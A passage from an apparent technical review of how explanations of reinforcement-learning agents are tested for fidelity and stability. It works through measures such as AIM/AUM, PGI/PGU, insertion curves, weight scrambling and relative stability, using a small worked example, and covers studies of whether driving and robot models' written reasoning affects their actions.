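| 5 | 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 6 | 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

In the Mastermind test, the number of updates needed before the loss stopped improving hardly changed as the game grew. A separate test on grids of different sizes used a different measure, the number of updates needed for the loss to reach a fixed target. That number rose with the number of states, but adding features made little difference. The loss can stop improving while the scores are still wrong, and nobody can compute exact scores for the larger games to check.

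In one published example, an agent has used four of its six guesses at a four-letter code and is about to try CCCB. The Shapley model gives most of the credit to guesses two to four and a neutral score to the first, which Beechey and Şimşek call redundant by this point. But guesses two to four leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. Only the clue from the first guess, AACA, rules out CCBC, because it shows that the third letter is C. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the agent ignored that clue and picked the right code by luck, its later guesses already reflected the clue, or the approximation is wrong.

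Beechey and Şimşek also trained FastSVERL's explanation models on states that earlier versions of the agent had visited. Giving more weight to actions that the final policy favours reduced the error, but not to the level achieved with fresh data. When the models learned alongside an agent that was still training, their error jumped each time the policy changed quickly. Updating the explanation models at least ten times for each agent update kept the error fairly low.

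A simpler variant drops the characteristic model. Whenever it needs v(C), it finds one recorded state that matches the known features and uses the policy's output there. Single samples are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of a model trained on exact values. It saved little time when explaining outcomes, where the value network accounts for most of the computation.

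This shortcut suits board games better than control tasks. Many Mastermind positions share the same first guess, but two Lunar Lander states almost never have exactly the same vertical speed, so there would be no match to draw. Beechey and Şimşek name continuous states as a key challenge and suggest training another model to generate plausible ones. They did not compare FastSVERL with other explainers.

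## How is the fidelity of an attribution measured?

Researchers usually test an attribution by changing the inputs it ranks highest and checking whether the policy's output changes. They then change the inputs it ranks lowest, which should make little difference. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes this pair of tests as the common approach for agents, whether the explanation picks out features, time steps or training data. For time steps, researchers measure the change in return, as in the StateMask experiments. For features, they mostly measure the change in the policy's output in a recorded state, which avoids playing out the rest of the episode.

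In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

A very small invented policy makes the measures easy to check by hand. It observes three features, a, b and c, and goes right if the following number is positive and left otherwise:

f = 2a + b + 0c − 1.5

In the state (1, 1, 1), f is 1.5, so the policy goes right. Feature c has a weight of zero, so it has no effect. Explainer A correctly ranks the features a, b, c, while Explainer B ranks them c, a, b.

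### Masking features and checking the action

Xiong and colleagues use two measures that mask features with a baseline value of zero. AIM stands for "accuracy on important features masked", and AUM is the same for unimportant features. Both give the share of states in which the policy still takes its original action:

AIM(K) = (1/N) Σ 1{π(s with its top K features masked) = π(s)}

AUM(K) = (1/N) Σ 1{π(s with its bottom K features masked) = π(s)}

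N is the number of test states, and the sum runs over them. A good explanation has a low AIM, because masking the important features should change the action, and a high AUM. (Xiong and colleagues at one point describe AUM as a measure of disparity, but they count higher values as better, which only makes sense for agreement.)

Masking features in the state (1, 1, 1) gives these results:

| Features masked with zero | Explainer A | Explainer B |
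|---|---|---|
| Top one | f = −0.5, left | f = 1.5, right |
| Top two | f = −1.5, left | f = −0.5, left |
| Bottom one | f = 1.5, right | f = 0.5, right |
| Bottom two | f = 0.5, right | f = −1.5, left |

Masking the top-ranked feature distinguishes the two explainers because it flips the action for A but not for B. Masking the top two flips it for both. Masking only the lowest-ranked feature doesn't change the action for either explainer, even though B wrongly ranks b last. At this end of the ranking, B's mistake shows up only when the lowest two features are masked.

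Because the result depends on K, Xiong and colleagues plot each measure against K and take the area under the curve. For images, they use only every tenth value of K to save time. In the example, a plain average over K = 1, 2 and 3 can stand in for the area. Explainer A has an AIM of 0 and an AUM of 2/3, and explainer B scores 1/3 on both. No explainer could get an AUM above 2/3 here, because K = 3 masks everything and the policy then goes left.

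These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. A random ranking of the three features has an expected AIM and AUM of 1/3, which is what B scored, so B's AUM is no evidence that its ranking reflects the policy.

Research on language classifiers has a similar pair of measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which use the size of the output instead of the chosen label. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after removing the important features, and sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else. If only the top feature counts as important, A has a comprehensiveness of 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 and B has 0. For sufficiency, A has 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and B has 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower value is better. If the important features are sufficient, the output should drop only slightly when the others are removed.

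Negative scores also complicate the ranking. Suppose an attribution gives a feature −3, meaning it counted strongly against the action the agent took. The feature comes first if features are ranked by absolute value and last if they are ranked by signed score. Masking it makes the original action more attractive, so the action won't flip however important the feature was. Xiong and colleagues try both rankings and keep the better result. This favors explainers with signed scores, which are tested twice, over SARFA and the blur method, which produce only positive scores in this comparison and are tested once.

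### What counts as missing

For the same policy in the state (0, 2, 1), f is 0.5 and the action is again "right". Masking a with zero changes nothing, because a is already zero. Masking b lowers f to −1.5 and flips the action. An explanation that ranks a first therefore fails the AIM test at K = 1, although a has the largest weight in the policy.

It isn't obvious that the explanation should fail, because it and the test measure different things. Compared with zero, a contributes nothing in this state, but a slight increase in a would raise f twice as much as the same increase in b.

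Sarpong and Commey list several alternatives to masking with zero: the feature's average, a value sampled from the data, or, for images, a blurred copy. If feature a averages 1 over the states the policy visits, masking it with the average raises f from 0.5 to 2.5. This is a large change, but it favors the action the policy was already taking, so AIM still registers no effect.

Lunar Lander has the same problem. Both leg-contact inputs are already 0 while the craft is in the air, so padding with zeros cannot show whether the policy relies on them during flight. A policy might fire its engine partly because the legs are not yet touching the ground, and the test would miss this.

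### Adding a little noise

Two other measures in XRL-Bench avoid removal altogether. PGI, the "prediction gap on important feature perturbation", is the average change in the output after adding a small amount of random noise to the top K features. PGU does the same for the bottom K:

PGI(K) = E[|f(s) − f(s′)|], with noise on the top K features of s′

PGU(K) = E[|f(s) − f(s″)|], with noise on the bottom K features of s″

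E is the average over the noise, which follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

With a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise has an average size of about 0.08. Explainer A's top feature has a weight of 2, so A's PGI for K = 1 is about 0.16. B's top feature has a weight of zero, so B's PGI is 0. For the lowest-ranked feature, PGU is 0 for A and about 0.08 for B. PGU therefore detects B's mistake about b at K = 1, where AUM did not.

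However, the noise almost never changes the policy's action. In the state (1, 1, 1), f would have to fall by 1.5 for the action to change, but it typically moves by 0.2 when noise is added to a. PGI measures how sensitive the output is near the current state, so an explanation can score well without identifying anything that would change the action.

The two measures favour different rankings at the state (0, 2, 1). Noise still changes f by about 0.16 when added to a and by 0.08 when added to b, so PGI favours ranking a first. AIM with zeros favours ranking b first. Plain gradients score a at 2 and b at 1, so they would do well on PGI. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero score a at 0 and b at 2, so they would do well on AIM. Both explainers describe this policy correctly, so a gap between them on either measure would reflect the choice of measure.

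Like SARFA, PGI depends on the scale of the rewards. Xiong and colleagues report values of about 5 to 6 for Lunar Lander and about 0.4 to 0.7 for Cart Pole, a pole-balancing game. Readers can use these values to rank explainers within one game, but not to judge which game's agent is easier to explain.

### Insertion and deletion curves

When an image has thousands of pixels, researchers usually change it in many small steps and plot the output after each one. A deletion curve starts from the original image and masks the highest-ranked pixels first. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion curve starts from a fully masked image and uncovers the highest-ranked pixels first, so a faithful explanation should give a quick rise and a large area.

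For the small policy in the state (1, 1, 1), f starts at −1.5. Uncovering features in explainer A's order gives values of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5 over the three steps, an average of 1.17. B's order gives −1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 0.17. A random order would average 0.5, so B is worse than random on insertion but equal to random on AIM and AUM. The results differ because insertion uses the size of f, whereas AIM and AUM use only whether f has crossed zero.

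Insertion and deletion can also give different results. In the Pong example, deleting the ball first lowers the Q-value by 7, from 10 to 3, but inserting it first raises the Q-value by only 4, because the bonus requires both objects to be visible.

Huber and colleagues used only insertion to test saliency maps for Atari agents. They left out deletion because it too closely resembles how perturbation methods produce their maps. They started from a fully masked frame, uncovered 84 pixels (about 1.2 percent of the frame) at a time, and recorded the network's output for the action it had chosen in the original frame. They repeated this for 1,000 states in each game and included random saliency maps as a baseline.

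The frames were masked with either black or random colours. Black deletes objects in most Atari games, while random colours fill the screen with noise.

They also measure two outputs, the action's Q-value and its advantage, which can favor different explanations. Suppose feature c in the small policy raises the Q-values of both actions by 10, as a high number on the score display might. The preference for right over left, f, is unchanged, so A's ranking is still the correct explanation of the choice. But uncovering c raises the Q-value of going right by far more than uncovering a does, so B would win an insertion test that measured the Q-value. Huber and colleagues noticed the same contrast in real maps. SARFA, which was built to explain choices, never highlighted the score display in the maps they looked at, while the other methods regularly did.

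Q-values need adjusting before they can be averaged over states. The Pac-Man agent's Q-values were around 1 in some states and around 50 in others, so a few states could have dominated the average. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by its value in the original frame. They chose this adjustment because it gave the least variation across states, and left the advantages unadjusted for the same reason. Low variation is desirable in a measure, but it doesn't show that the measure tracks fidelity.

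### Scrambling the network

Another kind of test changes the network and keeps the inputs the same. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for image classifiers. The tester replaces learned weights with random numbers, starting with the output layer and adding one layer at a time back to the input, and recomputes the explanation at each step. If the explanation depends on what the network has learned, it should change a great deal.

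Some explainers fail a test that compares their maps for a trained agent and for the same agent with scrambled weights. For example, an explainer that only traced the outlines of objects in a frame would produce the same map for both. The map might look convincing, since objects usually matter in a game, but it would contain no information about the agent.

Passing the test doesn't show that an explanation is right. Suppose explainer B computes the correct scores but, through a programming error, attaches each one to the wrong feature, giving a's score to c, b's to a and c's to b. That produces its ranking of c, a, b. Scrambling the weights from (2, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 2) changes B's ranking to b, a, c, so B passes the test even though both rankings are wrong. Huber and colleagues therefore used the test only to find methods that do not work at all, and did not tune any explainer to do well on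 it.

The test covered five perturbation methods, with 1,000 states from each of four games. The maps before and after were compared using three measures of similarity, which covered the order of the pixels' scores, local image structure and the direction of edges. Each map was also compared with an inverted copy, so that a map that had only switched its signs would not count as different.

Most of the methods passed, but the blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was scrambled. That is a serious fault, because the output layer has the most direct influence on which action the agent takes. Huber and colleagues tried painting the regions black instead of blurring them, which made hardly any difference. They also tried scoring each region by its effect on the chosen action instead of on all actions together, which made the maps depend much more on the output layer. The problem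 was therefore the formula that adds up squared changes over every action, which earlier gave a high score to a region with no effect on behaviour.

LIME did poorly on one of the three similarity measures because its maps kept the same edges after scrambling. This is probably weak evidence about its fidelity, because LIME sets the borders between its superpixels before it queries the network, so they don't depend on what the network has learned. A poor result can come from the format of an explanation, which is worth checking before rejecting the method.

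### Editing the reasons that a robot policy writes

In 2026 several groups applied the same logic to policies that write out their reasoning. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text and outputs movements for a robot or a car. Some of these models first write a sentence or more, such as a plan to slow down for a pedestrian, and then use that text as part of the input for producing the movement. Developers present the text as an account of why the robot or car acts, although it isn't strictly a post-hoc explanation because the policy writes it before acting. A tester can edit the text directly, which is impossible with a saliency map.

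Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separate faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance whether or not it is faithful. For reasoning to count as faithful, overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must make the car turn right, and the camera image must have no other route by which it could restore the original action. They prove that, given a perfect judge of consistency, a faithful policy would always write text consistent with its actions. The converse does not hold, because a policy can write consistent text while computing its action some other way.

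A test that edits a model's own text needs controls. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, first removed each model's text and put it back unchanged, and the driving did not change in any of 24 experiments. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, also paraphrased the text, because a model may react to new wording even when the meaning is the same. Their score is the average distance the planned path moves after an edit, minus the distance it moves after a paraphrase. To judge whether a movement is large, they compare it with the movement caused by blanking the cameras.

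These are the results for three models on the same set of driving events, as percentages of the effect of blanking the cameras:

| Edit to the text | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 26 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| Rewrite the decision to be wrong | 10 | 15 | 19 |

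Removing AutoVLA's text changes its output more than altering the text's meaning does. Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern, which is closer to what a faithful account would produce, but even the largest effect of changing its text is about a fifth of the effect of removing the camera input.

Deletion is the hardest of these edits to interpret. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a language model that decides whether to speak up in a group conversation. The model interrupted at 23 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent with its reasoning switched on, and at 99 percent with it switched off. Removing the text also changed the model's mode of operation, so the increase could not be attributed to the content of the reasons. An empty text is also a baseline value, and may be as unfamiliar to the policy as a blacked-out frame.

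Agreement between a model's text and its actions is weaker evidence of fidelity than the effect of editing the text. On another dataset, AutoVLA's path went to the side stated in its text in 187 of 202 scenes, yet inserting a decision from another scene barely moved the path. Perhaps the camera image or the driving instruction determines both the text and the turn. The text of ORION, another driving model, matched its actions better overall than that of either Alpamayo model. It does influence ORION's driving, but evidently not through its meaning. A text inserted by Nguyen and colleagues made the car plan a shorter path in 81.9 percent of steps. The same words shuffled into nonsense did so in 81.4 percent, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect on distance.

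The evidence on Alpamayo-1.5 is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues found that text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened the model's planned path on an empty road, and text about accelerating lengthened it. Their simulator looked unlike the model's training data, which probably made the model rely less on its cameras, and they regard the effect sizes as upper limits. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports no measurable influence from the text. Contradictory reasons led to nearly identical paths whenever the model had its cameras or a record of its recent motion. A complete absence of influence is hard to reconcile with the edits in the table, or with an experiment in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Collisions in that experiment fell from 15.3 to 10.7 percent of 300 difficult simulated drives when a second model steered the text towards correct statements. The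 text probably has a modest effect that is easy to miss when the cameras are working.

Alpamayo-1.5 also went to its stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This figure may understate the agreement, because Manalu and colleagues judged the side by where the path ended, and a car that nudges left around an obstacle on a road that bends right will still end up on the right.

A tester can also edit the scene and let the model write new reasons. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object that a model had cited, the new text no longer mentioned it, but the path did not always follow the new text. Foutter and colleagues painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's text and path were both appropriate and agreed with each other in 4.6 percent of cases. The figure was 7.6 percent for a model that Foutter and colleagues had trained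 for consistency. These percentages represent about three and five scenes, too few to establish that the training helped.

Two studies of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, seem to contradict each other. In one, Karnik and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with correct text, inverted claims, gibberish or nothing. The model completed 87 to 91 percent of its tasks with these replacements, compared with 86 percent with its own text. The replacements changed 19 to 27 percent of the gripper commands, but not in the direction the text called for. With 100 episodes per condition, the experiment could have missed a true effect of up to about 10 percentage points.

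Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, changed the instruction as well. They used ten tasks set in the same scene, so the robot cannot tell from the image which one to do. When they replaced the object names in the instruction with wrong ones, the success rate fell from 97.3 to 11.5 percent. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning that the policy writes for the correct one, the success rate rose to 59.3 percent.

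The two results are compatible. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, so the policy could complete its task without the reasoning. Occlusion similarly misses duplicated information on the screen, because the policy can still use the visible copy. Karnik and colleagues' experiment shows that DeepThinkVLA seldom needs its written reasoning when the instruction is correct, and Trinh and colleagues show that it can act on that reasoning when nothing else in its input specifies the right goal.

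## How is the stability of an attribution measured?

To measure stability, researchers change a state slightly, compute the attribution again and compare the two lists of scores. Most formulas divide the change in the scores by the change in the state, so a high value means the explanation is unstable. Some papers use "stability" for agreement between the explanations of separately trained models, or between repeated runs of an explainer on one input. An explainer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

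### The largest change nearby

Most later work builds on a measure from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*:

L(s) = max ‖e(s) − e(s′)‖ / ‖s − s′‖, over all states s′ within a distance ε of s

Here e(s) is the list of scores for state s, and ‖…‖ is the length of a vector. The measure is called local Lipschitz stability, after the mathematical property that a function's output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. It is local because two very different states can reasonably have different explanations.

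For the small policy f = 2a + b + 0c − 1.5, an explainer that reports the gradient gives (2, 1, 0) in every state, so L is 0. An explainer that multiplies each gradient component by its input gives a the score 2a. Changing a by 0.01 changes that score by 0.02, so L is 2. Both explainers describe the policy correctly, and L differs only because they report different kinds of score.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value of L is ideal, and they use L only to compare explainers. Even that comparison depends on the scale of the explainers' scores. Like PGI, L also grows with the scale of the rewards.

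Nobody can try every nearby state, so the two researchers used a search that picks each new trial based on earlier ones. They allowed 200 trials for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A shorter search tends to miss the worst case, so it probably made LIME and SHAP look more stable than they are. Even so, perturbation methods were generally less stable than gradient methods.

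A second version of the measure compares only inputs that already exist in the data. This suits agents because an arbitrary small change can produce an impossible state, such as a ground-contact value of 0.03 for a lander's leg when the value can only be 0 or 1. However, the data may not contain the nearby inputs that would reveal an instability.

### Percentage changes

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, deal with the problem of scale by using percentage changes. Their first measure is Relative Input Stability (RIS):

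RIS(s) = max ‖(e(s) − e(s′)) / e(s)‖ / max(‖(s − s′) / s‖, ε_min)

The divisions inside the vertical bars are done feature by feature, and the outer maximum runs over a sample of neighbours s′. The small constant ε_min keeps the denominator away from zero. Despite the name, a high RIS means low stability.

Percentages create a new problem when a score is close to zero. Suppose a state moves from (1, 1) to (1.01, 1) and its attribution moves from (0.50, 0.01) to (0.50, 0.03). The absolute ratio is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. The relative ratio is 200, because the second score has risen by 200 percent while the input has changed by 1 percent. If the first score had risen by the same 0.02, from 0.50 to 0.52, the relative ratio would have been 4. The high ratio therefore comes from a feature with almost no attributed importance, even though the ranking has not changed and a reader would hardly notice the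 difference.

Adding 1 to every score would cut the ratio from 200 to about 2 without making the explainer any more consistent. This could favor RISE, because it gives even irrelevant pixels a positive score. A score of exactly zero makes the formula divide by zero, which ε_min does not prevent. The same happens with any state feature that equals zero, such as the leg contacts of a lander in flight.

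In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of scores. It is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the two attributions above it is 0.999, so the near-zero score no longer dominates. They average it over all pairs of inputs with the same label, however far apart the inputs are. Their experiments used text classifiers, and this averaging transfers poorly to agents. A lander may fire its main engine once to slow its fall and once to correct its course, and the two explanations should differ.

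### Changes inside the network

Agarwal and colleagues also object that a network may process two similar inputs quite differently and still give them the same label. In a small network trained on a two-dimensional dataset, they found that some neighbours of a test point had the same predicted class as the point, but produced hidden-layer activity that resembled that of the other class. An explanation that changed along with the hidden layer would correctly reflect this difference.

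Two further measures therefore divide by the change in the network instead of the change in the input. Relative Representation Stability (RRS) uses the hidden layer's output h, and Relative Output Stability (ROS) uses the logits z:

RRS(s) = max ‖(e(s) − e(s′)) / e(s)‖ / max(‖(h(s) − h(s′)) / h(s)‖, ε_min)

ROS(s) = max ‖(e(s) − e(s′)) / e(s)‖ / max(‖z(s) − z(s′)‖, ε_min)

RRS requires access to the network's internals, whereas ROS needs only its outputs. But ROS divides by the absolute change in those outputs, so it again depends on their scale. If an evaluator used a DQN's Q-values as the outputs, multiplying all rewards by 10 would make ROS ten times smaller.

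Agarwal and colleagues link the measures through the smoothness of the network:

RIS < λL × RRS

L is the most that the hidden layer's output can change per unit of change in the input, and λ adjusts for the sizes of the two vectors. If the explanation follows the hidden layer closely and the hidden layer is smooth, the explanation cannot change much when the input barely changes. A similar bound connects RRS to ROS.

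The derivation of the first bound gives λ = ‖s‖ / ‖h(s)‖, but the published paper prints this fraction upside down. If a layer halves a single input, the input and the layer's output always change by the same percentage, so RIS equals RRS, yet the printed bound puts RIS below a quarter of RRS. Correcting the fraction does not fully repair the proof, which also treats percentage changes in individual features as if they were percentages of the whole vector's length. The researchers found no violations on three tabular datasets, which supports the bound for those networks but not in general.

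### Whether the neighbours share an action

The published measures differ in whether they leave out pairs of states between which the policy's action changes:

| Measure | Divides the change in scores by | Only neighbours with the same prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola) | Change in the input | Not in the formula, though the text asks that the prediction barely change |
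| RIS (Agarwal and colleagues) | Percentage change in the input | Yes |
| RRS (Agarwal and colleagues) | Percentage change in a hidden layer | Yes |
| ROS (Agarwal and colleagues) | Change in the logits | Yes |
| RIS in XRL-Bench (Xiong and colleagues) | Percentage change in the input | No |

Xiong and colleagues credit their formula to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, but it is the 2022 relative input stability (RIS) formula without the condition that the prediction stay the same when the input is perturbed. The omission matters more for agents than for many classifiers, because a policy may switch actions many times in an episode.

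In the small policy, one pair can make a large difference. Feature c has to be left out because its score is zero and the formula would divide by it. In the state a = 0.26, b = 1, f is 0.02 and the policy goes right. Multiplying each weight by its input gives a and b scores of 0.52 and 1 in favour of going right. If a rises to 0.28, the scores become 0.56 and 1, and the relative ratio is 1. If a falls to 0.24, f becomes −0.02 and the policy goes left. The scores in favour of the chosen action are then −0.48 and −1, and the ratio is about 36.

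All these scores are correct. RIS takes the maximum over the neighbours, so one neighbour on the other side of the switch is enough to make a faithful explainer look unstable. An evaluator can avoid this by excluding such neighbours, or by explaining the same action in both states.

### Explanations that change while the prediction holds

Instability is more worrying when the prediction stays the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for a small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would alter a classifier's saliency map as much as possible. The two photographs looked almost identical, and the classifier gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other, but the maps were strikingly different. Even random noise, added to images of handwritten digits, changed the explanations considerably while barely changing the predicted probabilities. Explanations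 from LIME and occlusion changed the most.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found similar changes for integrated gradients and two other types of attribution on two standard image collections. They trace the problem to how quickly a network's gradients change as its input changes. A network's output can stay nearly constant while its gradient changes sharply. For example, 0.01 sin(100x) never moves more than 0.01 from zero, but its gradient can swing from 1 to −1 when x changes by about 0.03. A gradient explanation that reverses over that distance is accurate. Some of the fragility therefore comes from the network itself, and a better explainer could hide it but not remove it.

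There is less evidence on agents. Huai, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations*, deliberately altered the explanations of trained agents, but one of their methods changed the input in ways that also changed the agent's action, and the other changed the network itself. XRL-Bench measures how explanations respond to small changes in an agent's input, but doesn't require the action to stay the same. Neither study shows how often an agent's explanation changes when its action does not. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found no accepted standard for measuring explanations of agents. Their table of about 20 methods that build readable agents lists a robustness test for only one, VIPER.

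### When stability and fidelity conflict

An explainer that returns the same scores for every state gets a perfect 0 on the Lipschitz measure, and also on RIS, RRS and ROS if none of its scores is zero, even if it never queries the policy. The scrambling test that Huber and colleagues used would reveal that it ignores the policy. Constant scores can be correct, though, as they are for the small policy, whose gradient is (2, 1, 0) everywhere. Evaluators need a fidelity test to tell the two cases apart.

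A faithful explanation has to change quickly wherever the policy does. *STACHE* (2025) maps these places for policies with discrete states. Starting from one state, it searches for the connected region of states where the agent takes the same action, and for the smallest changes to the state that would make the agent act differently. As agents became competent, they developed narrow regions for actions that require precision, such as picking something up, and broader ones for general movement. A stability test with a fixed neighbourhood would therefore include more changes of action around a pickup, and could penalise a faithful explainer most where the agent has to be precise.

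SmoothGrad, a gradient method, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's scores can change by at most G / (2σ) per unit of change in the input, where G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the spread of the noise. The same limit applies to a variant of LIME. Doubling σ halves the limit, so a user can make the explanation as stable as they like.

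However, smoothing makes the explanation describe a wider area. The gradient for velocity is 0 in one of ORCAID's two rules for Mountain Car and −0.5 in the other. On the border between the rules, SmoothGrad would average the two gradients and give about −0.25, which is wrong for both rules. A larger σ gives such intermediate values in more states.

The acceptable amount of smoothing depends on the explanation's purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model needs an exact trace of what influenced the output, including any reliance on background noise. Someone who wants to understand the broader phenomenon needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. An engineer investigating one bad move by a bot needs the exact trace. A reviewer who wants to know what a policy usually relies on is closer to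 the second case, but a smoothed explanation could hide a narrow region where the policy fails.

Training can reduce the conflict between fidelity and stability by making the model smoother. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) describes networks that output a coefficient for each feature along with the prediction. A penalty during training keeps these coefficients close to the network's real gradients, so that they change slowly and remain accurate. The weight of the penalty sets the trade-off between accuracy and stability. A post-hoc explainer cannot use this method because it has to take the policy as it is.

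### Explanations of retrained models

Two agents can earn similar scores for different reasons, and their explanations should then differ. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares agents trained with different algorithms on the Atari game Breakout. The agents trained with DQN and a variant of it relied heavily on the colour of the bricks, while those trained with two actor-critic algorithms, A2C and PPO, did not. Changing the colour severely damaged the performance of the DQN agents and left the actor-critic agents largely unaffected. An evaluator who expected the same attribution for all four would have counted a real difference between the agents as an error.

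Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this kind of disagreement is sometimes unavoidable. They consider rankings of features by their overall importance in a model and define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that feature is more important in the model.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training process might produce.
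- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.)

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of features, one model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. The two road-sign networks from earlier, one reading only direction and the other only distance, show why. A complete ranking has to put one of these features ahead of the other. A stable ranking has to use the same order for both networks, so it is unfaithful to the network that reads only the lower-ranked feature.

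The theorem's title refers to collinearity, meaning strong correlation between features, because correlated features can often substitute for each other. The theorem also requires that the training process not consistently favor one of the two. Height and vertical speed are correlated in a lander's recorded states, yet vertical speed ranked first for all three Lunar Lander agents that Qian and colleagues examined. The second-ranked feature did vary, so the theorem might apply there. The core proof is computer-checked and uses nothing specific to classifiers, so it also covers agents that meet its condition. The experiments covered only supervised learning, where 68 percent of 77 public datasets produced unstable rankings.

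Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains at least 25 models, averages the absolute SHAP scores and reports a tie when the models split about evenly over which feature ranks higher. For the road signs, averaging the marginal scores of the two networks would give each feature 0.25. This average describes what training tends to produce but is wrong about both networks. Someone who has to explain the one agent in use should prefer a ranking faithful to that agent, even if retraining would reverse it.

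Despite this result, an explanation can be both faithful and stable under small changes to the input. The correct gradient for the small policy is an example. A network can also have very smooth attributions that conflict with those of a retrained copy.

### Repeated runs on the same state

LIME and Kernel SHAP use random samples, so they can give different scores each time they explain the same state. This noise also affects the measures based on input changes. If a score typically varies by 0.01 between runs and the evaluator moves the state by 0.001, the Lipschitz ratio is around 10 even if the policy treats the two states identically. A smaller move makes the ratio larger. Using the same random samples for both states would remove much of the problem.

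Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure the noise directly. They run an explainer 50 times on one input, which gives each feature a distribution of scores, and check how far the distributions of two features p and q overlap:

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance d is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top-ranked features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold, 0.9 in the experiments. Two bell curves of equal width reach this threshold when their average scores are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. In the earlier RISE example with Q-values near 120, a pixel's score varied by chance by about 4 points, so two pixels would need average scores roughly 10 points apart for their order to count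 as reliable.

Conti and colleagues tested three explainers (LIME, SHAP and DiCE) and a random baseline on four tabular datasets, using classifiers rather than agents. SHAP generally had the most reliable rankings. On two datasets, its scores were almost identical across runs, which gave it the maximum separation.

They point out that a completely unfaithful explainer can also reach the maximum by giving each feature a different fixed score. But a faithful explainer can score badly when two features matter equally. The conditional Shapley values for the road signs were 0.25 for both direction and distance, so an explainer that estimates them by random sampling will order the two features by chance, however many samples it takes.

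## Which explainers score best when they are compared?

No explainer scores best on every test. The two main comparisons on trained agents are XRL-Bench, which Xiong and colleagues published in February 2024, and a study of Atari agents that Huber and colleagues published in its final form in July 2022. In XRL-Bench, the team's own method, TabularSHAP, did best when the test masked features with zero, and LIME did best when the test added a little noise. In the Atari study, with black masking, occlusion beat SARFA on Q-values in all four games but lost to it on advantages in all four. One method clearly won a November 2024 comparison, but its developers had trained it on almost the same task as the test.

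### Seven explainers on six games

Xiong and colleagues trained one agent for each game. In four of the games, the state is a list of numbers: Cart Pole (4 numbers), Lunar Lander (8), Flappy Bird (12) and Dunk City Dynasty (520). They compared seven explainers on these games and five on the other two, Breakout and Pong, where the agent sees images, because TabularSHAP and the version of LIME in XRL-Bench work only on lists.

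The table shows which explainer scores best on each fidelity measure. AIM masks the top-ranked features and AUM masks the bottom-ranked ones, while PGI and PGU add a little noise to the top-ranked and bottom-ranked features, respectively. A faithful explainer should have a low AIM and PGU, and a high AUM and PGI.

| Game | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty | TabularSHAP, 0.214 | TabularSHAP, 0.894 | LIME, 0.954 | LIME, 0.274 |
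| Lunar Lander | TabularSHAP, 0.116 | TabularSHAP, 0.693 | LIME, 6.179 | LIME, 3.755 |
| Cart Pole | TabularSHAP, 0.134 | TabularSHAP, 0.960 | GradientSHAP, 0.655 | Integrated gradients, 0.311 |
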